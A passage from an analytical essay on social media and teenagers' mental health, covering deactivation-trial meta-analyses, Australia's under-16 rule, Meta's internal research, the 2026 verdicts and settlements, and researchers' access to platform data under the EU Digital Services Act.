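| May and colleagues | 10 | 1,491 | Depression | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 | 7,160 | Depression | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 |

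Ferguson concluded that the average effect was no different from zero and that this undermined Haidt and Twenge's causal claims. Haidt's allies objected to how Ferguson had pooled the studies. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, Thrul, Devkota and colleagues reanalysed his 27 studies by length. Cutting back on or quitting social media made people feel worse in trials shorter than a week (−0.175 SD) and better in longer ones (0.156 SD). Ferguson's critics attribute the early decline to withdrawal. The Shores of Academia blog post *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* also alleged that some of Ferguson's data were wrong.

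The withdrawal explanation is plausible, but the newer reviews only partly support it. The 2026 preprint found larger effects on depression in longer trials, whereas Burnell and colleagues found no consistent pattern by trial length. The argument over whether the effect is zero matters less than it seems, because Ferguson's interval includes the 0.17 that Burnell and colleagues estimated. His null result is therefore compatible with a small benefit. Haidt and Rausch call the Burnell review among the most rigorous to date, but Burnell and colleagues describe their own result as only weak support for restricting use.

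The pooled figures may well be somewhat too high. The 32 trials averaged about 170 participants, or 85 per group, and by the simple formula for sample size, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.43 SD or larger. If small trials are published mainly when they find an effect, the published average overstates the true effect. May and colleagues adjusted for this and still found 0.25 SD, but such adjustments are uncertain with only ten trials. Participants also know whether they have given up social media, and many expect to feel better. The 2020 study, with more than 35,000 people, found effects about a quarter to a third as large as the pooled ones, though it removed only one platform at a time.

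### One number, two readings

Suppose doctors classify teenagers as probably depressed if they score above a cutoff on a questionnaire, scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and 10% of teenagers score above the cutoff. The cutoff is then 1.28 SD above the average. If social media raises every user's score by 0.1 SD, the cutoff is only 1.18 SD above the users' new average, and about 11.9% of users score above it.

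| How to state an effect of 0.1 SD | Result |
|---|---|
| Position of the typical user among non-users | 54th percentile instead of 50th |
| Variation explained, in equal groups of users and non-users | About 0.25% |
| Share above the clinical line | 11.9% instead of 10% |
| Relative rise in cases | 19% |
| Additional cases among 39 million American users aged 10 to 19 | About 730,000 |

A sceptic quotes the second row, Haidt's side quotes the last two, and both are correct. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) recounts that the Happier Lives Institute made this point about an effect of 0.09 SD, which many scholars would call trivial but which could mean substantial harm among millions of users.

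The calculation assumes that the effect is causal and that everyone shifts equally. If the 0.1 SD average shift came from a random tenth of users worsening by a full SD, 12.9% would be above the cutoff. If the shift happened only among contented teenagers, the number of cases would not change.

Haidt and Rausch use a version of this argument with a larger effect. They take a well-being scale with a mean of 51 and an SD of 7, on which a score below 41 indicates probable depression. If scores are normally distributed, about 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everyone's score by 0.22 SD, the gain they draw from the Burnell review, reduces this to about 5.0%, a fall of about a third. They call this a plausible result of two weeks of reduced use among young adults. The arithmetic is right, but they apply an average from student volunteers to a whole population and assume that people near the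 cutoff gain as much as the rest.

The same method gives a rough test of the historical claim. On a normal curve, the rise in depressive episodes among American girls from 12% to 23% corresponds to a shift of about 0.44 SD. An effect of 0.2 SD on every girl would account for a little under half of that, and the 0.06 SD from the 2020 Facebook experiment for about a seventh. Haidt and Rausch would answer that a few weeks without an app cannot undo years of use during puberty, or the loss of a social life that everyone else has moved online. They cite research by Orben, one of the sceptics, which found that the link between heavy use and lower well-being was strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. These objections are reasonable, but nobody has yet measured the larger effect they are meant to support.

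### Australia's under-16 rule

Since 10 December 2025 Australian law has required major platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Haidt and Rausch endorsed the rule and predicted that a widespread reduction in teenagers' use would substantially improve mental health across the population.

So far there has been no widespread reduction. The internet regulator, eSafety, published its first evaluation on 31 July 2026. For it, university researchers compared answers from more than 4,000 children and families before the rule and three months after it. The figures below come from Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Most Aussie teens still on social media 3 months after ban*.

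| Children under 16 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used social media at least daily | About 60% | About 58% |

Around half of the children who kept their accounts said the platforms had never checked their age. According to enikos.gr's *Αυστραλία*, more than 65% of children said the rule had made no difference to their lives, and they spent about as much time on sport, the arts and friends as before but used messaging apps and games more. Fewer children reported a fear of missing out.

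A smaller study in the British Medical Journal had similar results. Researchers from the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, some through fake or borrowed accounts (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)). Daily use fell slightly at ages 14 and 15 and rose among those over 16. The rule may have held back some growth in use, but the groups are too small to tell.

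Reporters who covered the two evaluations mentioned no result for depression or anxiety, and it is too early to expect one. If giving up social media improves a child's mental health by 0.2 SD, and 4.4% of children gave it up, the average child improves by 0.009 SD. Detecting that would take about 200,000 children in each survey. A null result on mental health from Australia's first year would therefore be evidence about enforcement, but almost no evidence about the effects of social media. The evaluation will run for two years, and the government has announced it will double the maximum penalty for platforms. If use falls sharply, researchers could compare children just under 16 with those just over.

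### Trials with teenagers

The trials Burnell and colleagues found included only students and adults, with an average age of 23. The main criticism in *We don't know how social media bans will affect youth*, a 2026 review that Odgers supervised, is that the experiments leave out the young people subject to the bans. Haidt and Rausch respond that younger teenagers are probably more sensitive, but nobody has tested that by experiment.

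In May 2026 the British government tried three restrictions in 309 households with children aged 13 to 17: a nightly curfew, a limit of 15 minutes per app per day, and the removal of social media apps. According to CNA's *UK teens report sleep, wellbeing gains under social media restrictions, study shows*, all three groups reported better sleep, mood and concentration, and the curfew was the easiest to keep. Many also felt cut off from friends, particularly on Snapchat. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, presented the findings as proof of real benefits (LBC's *Teens without social media are less stressed and better rested*), but the report warned against reading them as causal. The participants had volunteered, the researchers relied on self-reports, and coverage of the results does not mention the control group that the government had announced in March.

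A better test is under way in Bradford. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Children and parents to pilot social media bans, time limits and curfews* describes a trial with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in ten schools, funded by the Wellcome Trust and co-led by Orben. The pupils had joined by October 2026, according to Arab 48's *تجربة بريطانية تختبر أثر تقليل التواصل الاجتماعي في قلق المراهقين* (2026). The researchers randomise whole school groups instead of individuals, and for six weeks an app on some groups' phones limits their social media use. This captures part of the network effect, because a pupil's classmates cut back too.

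Pupils in the same year of the same school tend to be alike, so 4,000 of them provide less information than 4,000 independent volunteers. If the trial randomises 30 year groups of about 133 pupils, and 1% of the variation in their answers is between groups, a simple formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.14 SD. Adjusting for pupils' answers at the start of the trial would lower this figure. The trial should therefore detect an effect as large as the pooled estimate from other trials, but could easily miss one of 0.06 SD.

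If phone records showed that pupils had cut back and their anxiety or depression improved by about 0.2 SD, Odgers and Ferguson would find it difficult to explain the improvement by reverse causation. An interval close to zero under the same conditions would count heavily against Haidt and Rausch, who have committed themselves to large improvements from two weeks of reduced use. Either side could still argue about the longer term. On the historical question, Haidt's side would need to see depression fall in countries that enforce age limits and not in similar countries without them. Britain may offer such a comparison, since it plans an under-16 ban by spring 2027, and more than 300,000 young people will take part in research on its effects (Manga (2026), in *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens*).

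### Time on a platform and the order of posts

Almost none of this research isolates the effect of ranking. Surveys measure hours of use, and paying someone to leave Instagram removes messages from friends, notifications, camera filters and the habit of scrolling in bed along with the ranked feed. Facebook had no ranked feed when it reached the colleges that Braghieri and his colleagues studied, so the effect they found must have come from something else, which they thought was students comparing themselves with one another. Several of the worst dangers that Haidt and Rausch describe, such as sexual blackmail and bullying by private message, don't need a ranked feed either, though recommendations of self-harm videos do.

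Ranking could still matter by increasing the hours people spend on social media. In Meta's 2020 experiment, the chronological feed reduced time on Facebook, though some of that time moved to other apps. The experiment by Stray and colleagues, one of the few to change the ranking itself and measure well-being, found no improvement, but its participants had little exposure to the altered feeds. To isolate the effect of ranking on teenagers, researchers would have to let them keep the app and give half of them a different feed. The platforms themselves could do this most easily. Meta ran its own deactivation experiment in 2020, which became public only through a lawsuit.

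## Internal research on teenagers, the 2026 trials and the Meta settlement

### What Meta had measured

Meta's researchers asked teenagers about Instagram for years before the public saw any of the answers. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on slides about body image from the documents that Frances Haugen took from the company. On the best-known slide, from 2019, the researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

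The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Of these, 32% said Instagram made the problem worse, 22% said it made it better and 46% saw no difference. If, for illustration, half of all girls felt this way, about 16% of all girls would have said Instagram made the problem worse and 11% would have said it made it better. On the other eleven problems on the slide, such as loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

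The correction is fair, but like the original headline, it relies on what girls believed an app was doing to them.

Project Mercury could have provided better evidence. The public learned of it in November 2025 through a court filing by Motley Rice, a law firm that represents American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. The firm had obtained Meta's documents in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over internal documents. According to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, the firm made these allegations:

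- In 2020 Meta scientists worked with the survey company Nielsen to measure the effect of deactivating Facebook.
- People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.
- Meta published nothing and called off further work, and internally it blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company.
- One staff researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.
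- Meta later told Congress that it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

Meta says Mercury was a flawed pilot. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because of its method, and accused the lawyers of cherry-picking quotations. The underlying documents were not public at the time, and Meta was contesting their release.

Meta's criticism of the method is plausible, because a week is short and the participants may have expected to feel better without Facebook. But such expectations could affect any deactivation study, including the much larger one that Meta ran with outside academics later in 2020, which also found a small improvement in mood. That later study counts somewhat in Meta's favour because it suggests the company was still willing to investigate the question, although the results on mood appeared only in 2025.

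Mercury would have added little to the science, because independent economists had already published a similar finding from their 2018 deactivation study. It matters more as evidence about Meta's honesty, because it bears on what the company knew when it made public statements about safety. The allegation still has a gap, since the reported findings are about Facebook users in general and don't directly contradict a statement about teenage girls.

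### Arguing from design

Internal research helps plaintiffs only if a court will hear their case. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields technology companies from legal responsibility for what their users post, and for decades it ended most lawsuits over social media harms early. The lawyers for young users therefore sued over features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters.

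In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the combined cases, let many of these claims proceed. According to pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, an anonymous compilation of court rulings, she allowed negligence and design claims that did not involve publishing or monitoring other people's posts. But she held that Section 230 protected the use of algorithms to promote engagement, so plaintiffs in the federal injury cases could not attack engagement-based ranking directly as a design defect.

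The attorneys general of 33 states sued Meta together in federal court in October 2023, and other states sued separately. Fortune's *A bipartisan coalition of 33 attorneys general is suing Meta* (2023) reports that the joint complaint accuses Meta of issuing "profoundly misleading public reports" that played down its platforms' effects. The main claims differ in what the plaintiff has to prove.

| Claim | Alleged wrong | Typical plaintiff | Must the plaintiff prove an injury? |
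|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent or defective design | The company built features that encourage compulsive use | Young people, school districts | Yes, to that plaintiff |
| Failure to warn | The company knew of a risk and did not tell users or parents | Young people, school districts | Yes, to that plaintiff |
| Deception | The company misled the public about safety | States | Generally not, if the state seeks a penalty |
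| Children's privacy | The company collected data from under-13s without parental consent | States | No |

A state can win a deception claim while scientists still disagree about the size of the harm, because the claim depends on what the company said and knew. Leaked slides and abandoned studies are strong evidence for such a claim, even when they show little about teenagers' health.

### New Mexico and Los Angeles

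In New Mexico's case, a jury found on 24 March 2026 that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, and ordered it to pay $375 million. The state had accused the company of failing to protect children from sexual predators on Facebook and Instagram, and of not disclosing what it knew about addiction. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* explains that the sum is based on the state's maximum fine of $5,000 per violation. The total therefore implies 75,000 violations and is not an estimate of damage to anyone's health.

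A judge then had to decide whether Meta had also created a public nuisance. By August the New Mexico judgment was nearly $1 billion, according to EPIC, an American privacy group. *Meta урегулировала второй иск о зависимости подростков от соцсетей*, an article on the Russian trade site Sostav that cites Reuters, mentions an order to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health. This and the jury's $375 million add up to $942 million, so EPIC's figure is probably the total for both phases.

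The Los Angeles verdict came a day after New Mexico's and did concern mental health. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian named Kaley whom court papers call K.G.M., started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check her likes, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia as she compared herself with others. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the internal documents her lawyers used. In one, Meta staff found that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13.

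The companies pointed to her medical records, which indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and to her therapist, who had never recorded social media as a factor. They also argued that nobody had scientifically proved that social media causes mental illness. After a five-week trial, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. It was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products. Snapchat and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

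The verdict came ten years and ten days after Instagram announced its ranked feed, but this is weak support for the claim of a decade's delay, because outsiders could contest the harm well before the verdict. The attorneys general began investigating in 2021, about five years after the announcement, and sued in 2023, about seven and a half years after it. Kaley's lawyers also sued over much more than ranking.

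### One plaintiff and a population

The Los Angeles jurors had to decide whether Meta's and Google's negligence was a "substantial factor" in Kaley's problems. Under California's standard jury instructions, this is a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause, so jurors could believe everything the defence said about Kaley's home life and still find against the companies. The plaintiff has to show that the negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor, and nine of the twelve jurors are enough for a verdict.

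Epidemiologists ask instead how many fewer teenagers would be depressed without the platforms. The table compares the two questions by extending the earlier bell-curve example to other effect sizes. In that example, 100 in every 1,000 teenagers would be depressed without social media, and social media worsens every user's score by the same amount. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen depressed user would not have been depressed without social media.

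| Average effect | Depressed users per 1,000 | Additional cases | Chance that the platforms made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 SD | 111 | 11 | 10% |
| 0.10 SD | 119 | 19 | 16% |
| 0.22 SD | 144 | 44 | 31% |
| 0.44 SD | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Under these assumptions, even if the effect were around 0.2 SD, as in the pooled estimates that Haidt and Rausch rely on, social media would probably not be the cause of a randomly chosen teenager's depression. It would have to double the risk to be the more likely cause, a threshold that some American courts use as a rule of thumb in cases about drugs and chemicals. Yet in the third row, the platforms cause depression in 44 of every 1,000 teenagers. That would be a public health disaster, even though most depressed users could not prove from the statistics that the platforms had made them ill.

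A trial fills this gap with evidence about one person. Kaley was not a random user, and her lawyers could show when she started using the apps, how she used them and what she felt. A platform can also worsen or prolong an illness that a teenager would have had anyway. The table leaves out such cases, but a jury may count them.

Generalizing from one plaintiff to everyone else is no safer. If social media seriously harms 2% of teenagers and slightly benefits the rest, the average effect could be zero while thousands of people like Kaley have good claims. Haidt and Rausch asked readers to judge the science by the standard of a civil trial. The Los Angeles jury applied that standard to one young woman's case, so its verdict should barely change anyone's estimate of the average effect. The verdict is better evidence that some users suffer serious harm, though it comes from a single contested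 case that lawyers chose to bring.

### Appeals and later test cases

The Los Angeles judge refused Meta and YouTube's request to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July 2026 (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), challenging the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

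Kaley's case was a bellwether, one of a few test cases that courts try first so that both sides can estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. By early November 2026 no other bellwether brought by a young user had reached a verdict:

- The next plaintiff, R.K.C., settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube before a trial planned for the summer, then dropped the claims against Meta.
- S.J. and K.D.B., teenagers from Illinois and Mississippi, were due to have a joint trial in the autumn. TikTok and YouTube settled first. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) has the sequence).
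- Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements.

The first school district chosen for trial, Breathitt County in Kentucky, also settled with all the companies. Its lawyers said they would turn to the remaining 1,200 districts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit*.

In Legal Reader's *Meta Settles Social Media Addiction Suit Ahead of Bellwether Trial*, a Meta spokesperson says that trials, dismissals and settlements are all common in the bellwether process. The settlement terms are confidential, but Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Meta paid two teenagers that combined sum and that other settlements ranged from $2 million to $2.5 million. Meta's share of the Los Angeles verdict was $4.2 million, so it appears to be settling for amounts close to what it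 lost at trial. About 9,800 injury cases were still pending against the four largest companies.

Settlements also spare executives from testifying and keep internal documents from becoming public, according to The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026). This leaves people outside the case with less evidence, since much of what the public knows about Meta's research on teenagers came from discovery and trials.

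### The settlement with the states

The attorneys general's own case reached a jury in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, testified in the first week, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, in the second. The parties announced a settlement on 26 August, the day after Mosseri testified. Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, and it took effect the next day, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

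Published totals for the settlement differ, partly because some of the money is conditional. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) gives a total of up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. California's attorney general rounds this to $17 billion and says Meta will pay it over ten years. Reports of $18 billion include a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). New Mexico and Florida did not join the multistate settlement.

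Only about $12 billion of the settlement is certain. Meta will pay the remaining $5.3 billion or so if Google and TikTok both adopt similar rules and each pay the states about the same amount, as the legal scholar Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*. Meta's rules for teenagers would then also become stricter.

| Term | From Meta alone | If its rivals accept similar terms |
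|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, for five years | One hour, for ten years |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payment to the states | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the time limit and the night block. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, ban cosmetic surgery filters, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The settlement also prohibits further deceptive statements about safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

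An independent auditor, approved by both Meta and the states, will check compliance. The auditor can see staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, and can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The payment is weak evidence of what the company believes about the science, because the four states in the first trial were seeking roughly $200 billion, and even a 10% chance of losing that much would have been an expected loss of $20 billion.

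The dispute began with ranking, but the settlement does little about it. Teenagers can choose a feed that does not use personal data to order posts, but the personalised feed remains the default. Few may switch, since most X users in the 2023 experiment had kept the default. Those who do may spend less time on the apps, as Facebook users did in Meta's 2020 experiment. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes two opposed reactions. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance said young people had demanded such protections for years. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law project objected that the terms rely on parents and do not remove default algorithms designed to keep children from leaving.

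Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features not the engine* argues more harshly that holding attention is Meta's business model, and puts the settlement's cost at about ten days of the company's profit each year. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that his state had already won more in court, including a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors.

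### Objections from free speech and from the evidence

The US First Amendment limits government regulation of speech, and the Supreme Court said in 2024 that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The Court left open whether this covers feeds that only respond to users' behaviour. A law that dictated how Instagram orders posts, or barred 16-year-olds from reading them after two hours, would face a serious constitutional challenge. Meta gave up that defence by agreeing to the settlement. Calvert reports the complaint that the states obtained through a lawsuit what they could never have legislated, which critics call regulatory capture through litigation.

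The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the settlement on behalf of users, who did not consent to its terms. EFF (2026) objects that every user, adults included, will have to go through age estimation, and that attorneys general may gain power over content. It also objects that in most cases teenagers can avoid the limits only through their parents, who then learn a great deal about their online lives. The privacy objection to age estimation seems to me the strongest, since a platform cannot treat teenagers differently without estimating everyone's age.

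Free-speech objections also apply to the design theory that won in Los Angeles. An endless feed keeps people scrolling only if its content interests them, and Kaley's account of comparing herself with other people depends on what those people posted. The theory is strongest for features the company makes itself, such as a beauty filter or a 2 a.m. notification, and weakest for recommendations, where design and content are hard to separate. An appeal court could well draw the line between design and content differently from the trial judge.

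The evidence for the remedies is open to doubt, as is the evidence of harm. No randomised trial has tested a two-hour limit on two apps for teenagers across a whole country. Teenagers who run out of time on Instagram may open TikTok instead. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will only truly work if TikTok and YouTube adopt them, though Meta would also benefit commercially if its rivals had the same limits. Australia's experience suggests that the age checks may be the weak point.

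These doubts are reasons to measure the results, but they don't show that the terms will fail. The limits are moderate, and if they don't work, the main downsides will be annoyance for some teenagers and a loss of privacy.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

In 2020 a Meta employee compared the company's silence to that of cigarette makers, and lawyers, attorneys general and newspapers have repeated the comparison since. The legal histories are similar in that internal research showed what the companies knew, states sued over deception, and a settlement came before most individual claims had reached a jury. In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers agreed with 46 states to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years and to stop marketing to young people.

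The medical evidence against cigarettes is much stronger. Smokers are at least 15 times as likely as non-smokers to develop lung cancer. By the reasoning in the table above, at least 14 of every 15 smokers with lung cancer would not have had it without cigarettes, so proof that smoking causes lung cancer in the population is nearly proof that it caused each patient's cancer. For the heaviest teenage users of social media, even the unadjusted risk of depression is only about double. Teenagers also use the apps to keep up friendships, and cigarettes have no benefit of that importance. The comparison with tobacco is therefore good for corporate conduct but poor for the size of the harm, though people who use it to criticize the companies' conduct often seem to want readers to think the harms are similar too.

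The 1998 agreement also required the cigarette companies to put their litigation documents on public websites, and researchers have used them since. Meta's settlement gives an auditor access to raw data that academics have wanted for years. But Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the non-profit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If the auditor finds out whether a two-hour limit improves teenagers' sleep or mood, parents and outside researchers may never see the result.

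## Who may study platform data, 2018 to 2026

Lawyers could demand Meta's internal documents, and the settlement's auditor can see its raw data. University researchers have had weaker options. They can ask a company for permission, claim a legal right to data where one exists, or collect the data themselves. Between 2018 and 2024 the companies withdrew much of researchers' access and tried to stop some of the independent collection. The European Union has since created a legal right to data, but it had produced very little by late 2026.

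### How permission shrank

Before 2018, Facebook let outside apps collect data about their users and, for some years, about those users' friends. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, used this access for a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed it, and through them he obtained data on up to 87 million people. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. After newspapers exposed this in March 2018, Facebook sharply limited the data apps could collect, and researchers who had used the same access for honest work lost it too.

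In April 2018 Facebook agreed to a safer arrangement called Social Science One, which Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford had designed. Facebook would supply data on the links people shared, academics would choose the projects, foundations would pay for them, and Facebook would have no veto over the results. Facebook's staff struggled to reconcile the plan with privacy law, and by August 2019 the foundations were threatening to withdraw. The main dataset arrived in February 2020, 22 months after the announcement. It covered about 38 million links, and Facebook had added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out what any one person had clicked.

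The noise made the dataset poor for studying single stories, though it was still good for broad patterns. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the noise is typically about 2,000 views. That barely matters for a link with a million views, but it is four times the true count for a link with 500 views from one age group. Random errors partly cancel when researchers add up many links. For 10,000 of these small links, the true total is 5 million views and the typical error is about 200,000, or 4%.

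Facebook's dataset also contained a serious error. In September 2021 the company admitted that the American figures left out about half of its US users, the ones whose political leaning it could not infer. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. By then researchers had worked for a year and a half with data that probably overrepresented politically engaged Americans, and they could hardly have found the error from the dataset alone.

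In August 2021 Facebook also disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who were collecting data independently. Thousands of volunteers for their project, the Ad Observatory, had installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing them. Facebook objected that the researchers were scraping (collecting data from web pages automatically) and argued that a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. The FTC replied publicly that the order allowed for good-faith research in the public interest.

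Facebook's privacy concern had some basis, since an extension can collect the names of people who never agreed to take part, such as someone who comments under an advertisement. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reviewed the code and found that it did not collect users' own posts or information about their friends. When Facebook closed the accounts in this dispute over advertisements, the team also lost access to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, which disrupted its research on misinformation.

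Twitter had been the most open large platform. From January 2021, approved academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Twitter ended this in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, put the price of its "Pro" tier at $5,000 a month or more. That tier at first allowed a million posts a month, so a tenth of the old volume cost at least $60,000 a year. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies. But free access had also distorted the field, because many researchers chose Twitter for its data although far more people used Facebook and YouTube.

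Meta closed CrowdTangle in mid-August 2024, according to Punto Informatico's *DSA*. Journalists and election monitors had used it to watch public posts spread in near real time. Meta argued, correctly, that counts of likes and comments are a poor guide to what people see. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, gives better evidence because it includes view counts. But fewer people can check that evidence, because Meta admits only approved researchers, mostly from universities and non-profits, and most newsrooms lost access.

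### The companies' objections

Kogan was a university researcher, and his case is a fair reason to make personal data hard to get. A person's viewing history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy even after the company deletes their name. The danger is much smaller for posts by politicians and publishers, which anyone can read.

Companies also fear that data on ranking would help rivals and spammers, which is the reason X gave for withholding part of its code. This is a reasonable objection to publishing the details of a working spam filter, but a weaker one to publishing a formula the company has already replaced. A regulator can also let researchers analyse sensitive data on a secure computer that prevents copying.

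The newest objection to researcher access comes from the market for AI training data. Language model developers want the same human writing that social scientists do, and platforms cannot easily tell a professor's scraper from an AI firm's. According to *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025), platforms have restricted access or raised its price to protect their advantage in AI. A company can reasonably refuse to give away text it could sell, but that is a better reason to check who is asking than to charge everyone. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a keynote that the platforms that call their data too sensitive for researchers regularly sell them to paying customers, as reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

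### What Article 40 allows

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic debate, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Research on polarization or teenagers' mental health could therefore qualify if it concerns the EU. The Commission extended this requirement to ChatGPT in August 2026, when it designated the service a very large search engine.

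Article 40 has separate rules for public and non-public data.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who may apply | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profits | The same, but only with a post at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country of the platform's EU base |
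| Examples | Public posts, likes, view counts | What individual users saw, data behind recommendations, internal tests |
| Time limit | No "undue delay" | 80 working days for the regulator's decision |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the detailed rules for access to non-public data. Researchers may ask for changelogs and for the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a feature to randomly chosen users and compares them. The right to ask for test results could be very valuable, because for years outsiders lacked evidence such as Facebook's tests of its 2018 formula.

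Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides who may study data from most large platforms, although researchers can apply through the regulator in their own country. According to the Irish regulator's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), researchers must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk, and must use them only for that purpose. They must also disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge, but they don't have to live in the EU.

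If the regulator approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" with a date and conditions for access. The company then has 15 days to ask for a change. It can argue only that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Commercial interests alone do not justify a refusal, but the regulator can impose stricter conditions because of them.

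A company that loses this argument can ask for mediation at its own expense. If every step takes the maximum time, the regulator's 80 working days last 16 weeks, the company's objection and the regulator's answer take about four more, and arranging and completing mediation takes another 13. The total is about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, and the regulator can extend its own deadline. The company may also go to court, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure.

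### What researchers had obtained by late 2026

Regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September Weller said regulators had still not approved any applications.

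*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the rejections. The team wanted to know whether paid influencers and political livestreams on TikTok had unfairly amplified candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions. They had not proved that they worked for universities, because their documents were in a language the regulator does not officially use. Goanta and Iamnitchi partly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application, and they advise colleagues to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. Strict checks are defensible for such data, but this team failed even though two of its members had taken part in a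 pilot of the procedure, and a smaller university without specialist lawyers will probably find it harder.

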